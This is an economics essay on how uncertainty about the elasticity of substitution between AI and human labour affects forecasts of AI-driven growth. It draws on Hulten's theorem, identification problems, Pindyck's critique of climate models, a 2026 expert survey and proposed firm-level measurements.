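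(s m^ρ + 1 − s)^(1/ρ)

where s is AI's cost share at the start. The table shows the percentage rise in output.

| AI input multiplied by | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.9 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% | 1.3% | 1.7% |
| 10 | 1.8% | 4.2% | 8.8% |
| 100 | 2.0% | 7.5% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 2.0% | 10% | 160% |

After a doubling, the forecasts for the lowest and highest values of σ differ by only 0.7 percentage points, and American growth often varies by more than that from year to year. After a thousandfold increase, the gap is very large. By the time we can tell clearly from output which σ is right, much of the growth people wanted to forecast will already have happened.

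The first row is so uniform because of a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. In an efficient economy, the effect of a small change in an input depends only on that input's cost share. Doubling AI input raises its log by 0.69, and 2% of 0.69 is 1.4%, whatever the value of σ. Baqaee and Farhi extended the theorem by adding a second term, which captures how the cost share itself changes as the input grows. In this model the extended formula is

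ln(output growth factor) ≈ s ln m + ½ ρ s(1 − s)(ln m)²

and σ enters only through ρ in the second term. For a doubling, that term subtracts about 0.5 percentage points at σ = 0.5 and adds about 0.2 at σ = 2. For a thousandfold increase the extended formula breaks down too. At σ = 0.5 it implies that more AI would cut output by 28%, so only the full production function will do.

Some of the lowest growth forecasts avoid σ by relying on Hulten's theorem. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) summarises one by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who assumes that AI will affect 4.6% of tasks within ten years and save 27% of labour costs on each. He therefore forecasts a productivity gain of at most 0.71% over the decade. A forecaster who expects such small changes does not need to know σ.

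The theorem also works fairly well for larger changes. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario for 2030 in which AI performs 12% of the work that people did before and cuts its cost by 36%. Hulten's theorem gives a productivity gain of 3.2%, and the paper's exact solution, with σ = 0.5, gives 2.9%. Repeating the exact calculation with σ = 2 and unchanged input prices gives 4.0%. Spread over several years, the difference of 1.1 percentage points between the two exact results would be very hard to find in national statistics.

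Korinek and Jones's team also argue that the small effects of AI on the labour market so far could mean either that AI will never matter much or that the economy is at the very beginning of a drastic change. AI raises 2030 output by 1.6% in their modest scenario and by 32% in their extreme one, but almost all of that gap opens after 2027. All the scenarios use σ = 0.5, a value they trace to a 2019 estimate of substitution between three broad groups of occupations. Even a forecaster who knew σ exactly would therefore learn little from today's data about which scenario is under way.

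### Why a rising cost share is ambiguous

AI's cost share is more sensitive to σ than output is. When AI input doubles from a 2% share, the share falls to 1.0% if σ = 0.5, barely changes if σ = 0.9, and rises to 2.8% if σ = 2. These figures assume that AI keeps doing the same tasks. If AI also takes over new tasks, its share can rise even when σ is low.

Peter Diamond, Daniel McFadden and Miguel Rodriguez proved in 1978 that this problem arises more generally. Stewart and Li, in *Are factor biases and substitution identifiable?*, quote the 1978 conclusion that the same data could have come from a production function with "an arbitrary elasticity or bias at the observed points". "Bias" here means technical change that favours one input over another, such as automation.

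In the AI model, an economist observes output, AI's cost share and the quantities of the inputs in each year, but does not directly observe the automated share or the general level of productivity. For any σ, the economist can choose values for these two unobserved variables that match output and the cost share exactly.

Suppose over ten years AI input grows tenfold, AI's cost share rises from 2% to 4%, and output rises by 24%, or 2.2% a year. The table gives three explanations that fit these facts equally well, assuming AI starts by supplying as much work as the human workforce. The last column shows what would happen if AI input grew another hundredfold and AI took over no further tasks.

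| σ | Automated share, start to end | Change in output due to AI | Change due to everything else | Further gain from 100 times more AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5% to 39% | +103% | −39% | 4% |
| 0.9 | 2.9% to 6.7% | +24% | 0% | 16% |
| 1.45 | 0.35% throughout | +7% | +16% | 47% |

An economist could reject the first explanation because it requires the rest of the economy to become 39% less productive in a decade. The other two are harder to tell apart, because other sources of productivity growth add nothing in one and about 1.5% a year in the other, and rich countries have experienced both. Aggregate data can therefore narrow the range for σ, but only with an assumption about how other technology changed. An independent count of the tasks AI performs would distinguish the last two explanations, because AI does about 20 times as many tasks at the end in one as in the other.

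Economists have tried to get round the theorem by restricting how technology can change. Rainer Klump, Peter McAdam and Alpo Willman assumed that the productivity of each input follows a smooth path, and estimated the production function together with the equations for the cost shares. The results on American data from 1953 to 1998 were encouraging. Stewart and Li applied the same method to Canadian data for 1961–2012, which should have been ideal because one agency had compiled them consistently. They could reject σ = 1, but several combinations of σ and technical change gave local best fits, and the method could not convincingly separate their effects. In their view, the Canadian results are an instance of the theorem.

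The smooth path is itself a prior. It may be reasonable for capital in general, but AI has improved in jumps, and firms have taken up new uses quickly once models became good enough.

### Testing a forecast for dependence on its prior

The simplest test is to compare the distribution of σ before and after seeing the data. Suppose a forecaster considers σ = 0.5, 0.9 and 2 equally likely. AI input then doubles, and output rises by 1.7%, exactly what σ = 2 implies. Other influences on output have a standard deviation of one percentage point. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each σ by how likely the observation would be if that σ were true. Even with this exact match, the probability of σ = 2 rises only from 33% to 36%.

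The data raise the first forecaster's expected gain from a thousandfold increase in AI input from 57% to 62%. A second forecaster, who gives σ = 2 a prior probability of 10% and splits the rest evenly among the other values, expects a gain of 21% before seeing the data and 24% after. The critics are right in this example, because the data change each forecast by at most five percentage points, while switching priors changes it by more than 35.

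Many forecasts fail the first test because they never update σ. Tadepalli's simulation, for example, leaves the distribution of σ unchanged. But not every input depends on the prior to the same degree. The same simulation bases the growth of AI time horizons on measurements, with a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time, and a different forecaster would have to use much the same range.

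Reporting results separately for each σ removes the need to agree on a prior. Any average over σ lies between the lowest and highest results for individual values. In Tadepalli's simulation, the share of draws with a software intelligence explosion runs from 34% at σ = 0 to at most 56%, so no prior on σ can move it outside that range. Forecasts of output are not similarly constrained. The table shows how many tasks AI would have to perform for growth to average 30% a year over ten years, if AI input reaches 1,000 times the workforce by the end. The last two columns give the probability of reaching that level of automation under two priors for the automated share.

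| σ | Automated share needed | Chance if any share from 0 to 100% is equally likely | Chance if any share from 0 to 50% is equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 27% | 0% |
| 2/3 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 38% | 62% | 24% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 99% | 99% |

A single probability of explosive growth is a weighted average of one of these columns, with weights that come from the prior on σ. The second column involves no prior. A reader who thinks AI will perform about half of all tasks can see that the forecast depends on whether σ is nearer to two thirds or to 0.9.

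Rankings of which input matters most need the same scrutiny, because an input with a narrow range looks unimportant. The output ceiling grows at g/(1 − σ), where g is the rate at which the human share of tasks shrinks. The log of this growth rate is a sum of two terms, one for g and one for σ. If the forecaster draws g and σ independently, the variances of the two terms add, and each input's share of the total variance can be calculated exactly.

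If g lies between 1.7% and 17% a year, with equal probability for each doubling, and σ is uniform between 0.3 and 0.6, the range from the capital–labour studies, then σ accounts for about 5% of the variance. Its share rises to 34% if its range is 0 to 0.83, and to 53% if its range is 0 to 0.95. A forecaster could therefore describe σ as a minor input or the most important one by changing only its range.

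Some rankings depend little on the prior on σ. Efficiency returns are lower than capability returns in 80% of Tadepalli's draws, which makes efficiency the likely bottleneck on an explosion. With the other inputs at their baselines, this ordering holds even at σ = 0. It still depends on those inputs and on what the model leaves out.

### Pindyck's charge against climate models

Climate economists have had this argument about integrated assessment models, which link emissions, warming and economic damage. Governments use them to estimate the social cost of carbon, the harm done by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. In *Climate Change Policy*, Pindyck (2013) called the models "close to useless" for policy because arbitrary inputs have huge effects on their results.

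Defenders of climate policy models suggested giving the uncertain inputs probability distributions and running Monte Carlo simulations. Pindyck (2015), in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy*, argued that nothing can be learned from putting arbitrary distributions into an arbitrary function. He had given three plausible distributions for future warming the same mean and variance, and they still implied very different amounts that society should pay to avoid the warming.

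The same thing can happen with σ. Suppose one forecaster gives equal probability to 0.5 and 0.9, and another gives 80% to 0.6 and 20% to 1.1. Both distributions have a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.2. With half the tasks automated and AI input a million times the workforce, mean output is about 90L for the first forecaster and 3,080L for the second. With AI input only a thousand times the workforce, mean output is about 19L and 26L, so Pindyck's objection is much stronger for forecasts that assume an enormous supply of AI.

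Pindyck's deeper complaint is about the equations. The best-known climate model assumes that damage rises with the square of temperature, but no theory or data can show whether it should be the cube. Studies of weather cover short periods and small fluctuations, so they reveal little about decades of warming by 5°C. AI forecasters have a similar problem when they observe only small changes and then apply a function with a constant σ to a thousandfold increase in AI.

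Pindyck also thought that modellers had too much freedom. Nordhaus put the social cost of carbon at $11 a tonne, while the economist Nicholas Stern recommended policies consistent with more than $200. Most of the gap came from the discount rate, which sets how much future harm counts today, and Pindyck concluded that anyone who had chosen a discount rate hardly needed a model. He also argued that the models' size and complexity made the results look more scientific than they were, and compared them with the computer models of the early 1970s that predicted the economy would collapse as natural resources ran out.

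Pindyck's point about climate damage applies only partly to AI. He argued that nobody had any relevant data on that damage, whereas economists have thousands of estimates of how machines substitute for labour, although none measures exactly the right thing. AI is also easier to study, because a firm can use a hundred times more of it and record what happens, while researchers can't run an experiment that warms the planet by 5°C.

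### The replies

Pindyck set out the defenders' arguments before rejecting them. The defenders say that every model simplifies and economists use models anyway. They also say that climate change involves so many interactions that people need some kind of model to follow them. Without one, they argue, governments would fall back on expert opinion, and the experts would rely on mental models that nobody could inspect.

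The best defence of a prior on σ is that a forecaster who uses only σ = 0.5 also has a prior, which puts all the probability on that value. A stated distribution at least lets readers see how much weight the forecaster gives to values above one and object to it.

Pindyck's preferred alternative has the same weakness as the models, though it is easier to see. He proposed asking experts for the probabilities of a few catastrophic outcomes. In his example, losses of 10%, 30% and 50% of GDP have probabilities of 20%, 10% and 5%, which gives an expected loss of 7.5% of GDP. Doubling the smallest probability raises the expected loss to 10%, and no data could show which figure is right. He favoured the method because it is simple and involves no claim to know more than the experts do. A growth forecast with a published prior and a table of results for each σ would meet much of that standard.

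Climate modellers have since become more explicit about what they don't know. Cai describes a survey in which experts' preferred discount rates had a median of 2%, a mean of 2.27% and a standard deviation of 1.62 percentage points. Modellers can now use this spread instead of picking a value that suits them, although the survey did not settle the disagreement.

Forecasters of AI growth often warn against taking their numbers literally. Tadepalli says that even someone who fully accepted the model could not get a precise probability of an explosion from the data, which are noisy and mostly predate current AI development. Ege Erdil, *GATE*'s lead author, has said that he does not predict the 30% growth that the model produces with some reasonable inputs. In *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025), Potlogea and Ho, who also worked on *GATE*, consider its default growth of 23% in 2027 extremely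 unlikely.

Potlogea and Ho nevertheless kept the most important constraints on growth as optional settings. They explain that as they add more bottlenecks to make the results less extreme, it becomes less clear whether they are "forcing the model to produce a particular desired outcome". This is a fair worry about adjusting a model after seeing its output. But leaving a bottleneck out amounts to assuming that it has no effect, and a modeller who knows that it exists has no reason to prefer that assumption.

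The default simulation also matched actual investment poorly. Its best plan was to invest $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about 50 times the commitment to OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project. Potlogea and Ho could not identify the main cause of the gap, and concluded that people should treat it as at least some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. The gap is also evidence, probably stronger, that the model is wrong, since investors had a great deal of money at stake.

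They defend a moderate shift towards expecting faster growth partly by pointing out that both sceptics and enthusiasts criticise *GATE*. This argument is weak because both groups can be right about different errors, and those errors need not cancel. Their better argument is that explosive growth still occurred around full automation when they switched on all three optional brakes together.

### The 2026 survey of economists

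A forecaster could ask experts directly instead of using a model. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) did this for the Forecasting Research Institute between October 2025 and February 2026, in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Their final sample had 69 economists, 52 people working on AI in industry or policy, 38 forecasters with unusually accurate records, and 401 members of the public.

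The median forecast was for American GDP to grow 2.5% a year, compared with 2.0% in typical medium-run official and private forecasts. Karger and colleagues then asked about a rapid scenario in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Economists gave it a 14% chance on average. Experts expected growth of about 4% a year if it happened. Economists alone expected 3.5% in the late 2040s, with an 80% range from 1% to 7%, and the AI specialists expected 5.3%.

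These answers are very hard to explain with a low σ. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, growth of 3.5% instead of 2.5% would make the American economy 25% larger in 2050. Even if tasks could not substitute for each other at all (σ = 0), plentiful AI would raise output by 25% after taking over only 20% of the tasks that people do. At σ = 2/3, 7% would be enough. In the scenario, AI can do most tasks from 2030, so the economists must expect firms to leave most of AI's abilities unused for 20 years, or expect something other than human labour to hold back output.

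The reasons they gave support this reading. The Forecasting Research Institute's web summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, mentions slow and uneven adoption, the years needed to build power plants and data centres, an ageing population and political instability. Some economists also pointed out that no developed economy has ever sustained growth above 10%. Only slow and uneven adoption has much to do with the automated share, and none of these reasons is an estimate of σ.

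Most of the disagreement was about what very capable AI would do to the economy, rather than how soon it would arrive. The survey team attributed only 5.2% of the variance to differences between the scenarios, according to *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. This gives some support for studying economic inputs such as σ further, although "economic effects" also covers adoption, regulation and everything else on the list above.

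Such a survey adds evidence only where the experts know something the models leave out. Otherwise it is another prior. Economists have studied how long firms took to adopt electricity and computers, so their doubts about adoption are informative. On σ for advanced AI, however, they have the same weak studies as everyone else. If the experts formed their views partly from published models, a forecaster who averages the survey with those models counts some evidence twice.

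The sample also limits how much readers can rely on the forecasts. Only about 3% of the invited experts completed the survey, which took eight hours on average, and those economists were younger and more often European than the group they came from. Karger and colleagues corrected for these differences and found little change. The accurate forecasters became known for their results on geopolitical questions over a few years, and nobody has a record of predicting the effects of machines that can do most human work.

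A median also doesn't show the upper tail of the distribution, which has the most influence on average output. When Karger and colleagues combined the individual forecasts into one distribution, they capped growth at 10% a year to stop extreme answers from distorting the results, but some experts had forecast growth well above that. The combined distribution therefore can't show how much probability experts give to growth of 30%, and it is better suited to checking the middle of a simulated forecast than its upper tail.

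Unlike a prior on σ, the survey's forecasts will eventually be tested against outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to start with those for 2030. This would show which group to trust more on ordinary growth, but the forecasts for the rapid scenario can be scored only if that scenario occurs.

### Measurements that would narrow σ

The best places to measure σ are firms where AI already accounts for a large share of costs. In Baqaee and Farhi's extended formula, the effect of σ on output is proportional to s(1 − s), where s is AI's cost share. This product is tiny at a 2% share and largest at 50%. At a 20% share, doubling AI input raises output by 11% if σ = 0.5 and 17% if σ = 2, a gap about nine times as large as at a 2% share. A single firm can also measure its own output more precisely than a statistical agency can measure the effect of AI on GDP.

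An economist would also need to know which tasks AI was doing before and after the change. Tadepalli describes a project at Anthropic that sorted its model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by staff time and rated how far AI had automated it. Anthropic published only the totals. With ratings for each task, repeated over time, economists could observe the automated share directly instead of inferring it from spending. That would remove most of the ambiguity that Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez identified.

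A company could then give randomly chosen teams 10 or 100 times the usual AI budget, keep their staff and the division of tasks between people and AI the same, and measure how much more they finish. The experiment should last long enough for teams to reorganise their work, because substitution is usually harder in the first few months than over several years. It should also measure quality, since teams might use the extra AI to do the same number of tasks better.

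Falling AI prices are another source of evidence. Tadepalli cites estimates that the price of reaching a fixed score on AI benchmarks has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year. If AI keeps the same tasks while its price falls tenfold relative to wages, the ratio of spending on AI to spending on people changes by a factor of 10^(σ−1). A firm that starts with AI at 20% of its costs would end at about 7% if σ = 0.5, 17% if σ = 0.9, 24% if σ = 1.1 and 71% if σ = 2. Spending records could therefore show whether σ is above or below one, even if it is close to one.

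Such studies would measure σ inside firms, while forecasts for the whole economy also depend on how easily customers switch between products that use more or less AI. Economists could estimate this switching from changes in prices and sales as AI makes some products cheaper. They would need to follow industries where human work is hard to avoid, such as construction and care, as well as software.
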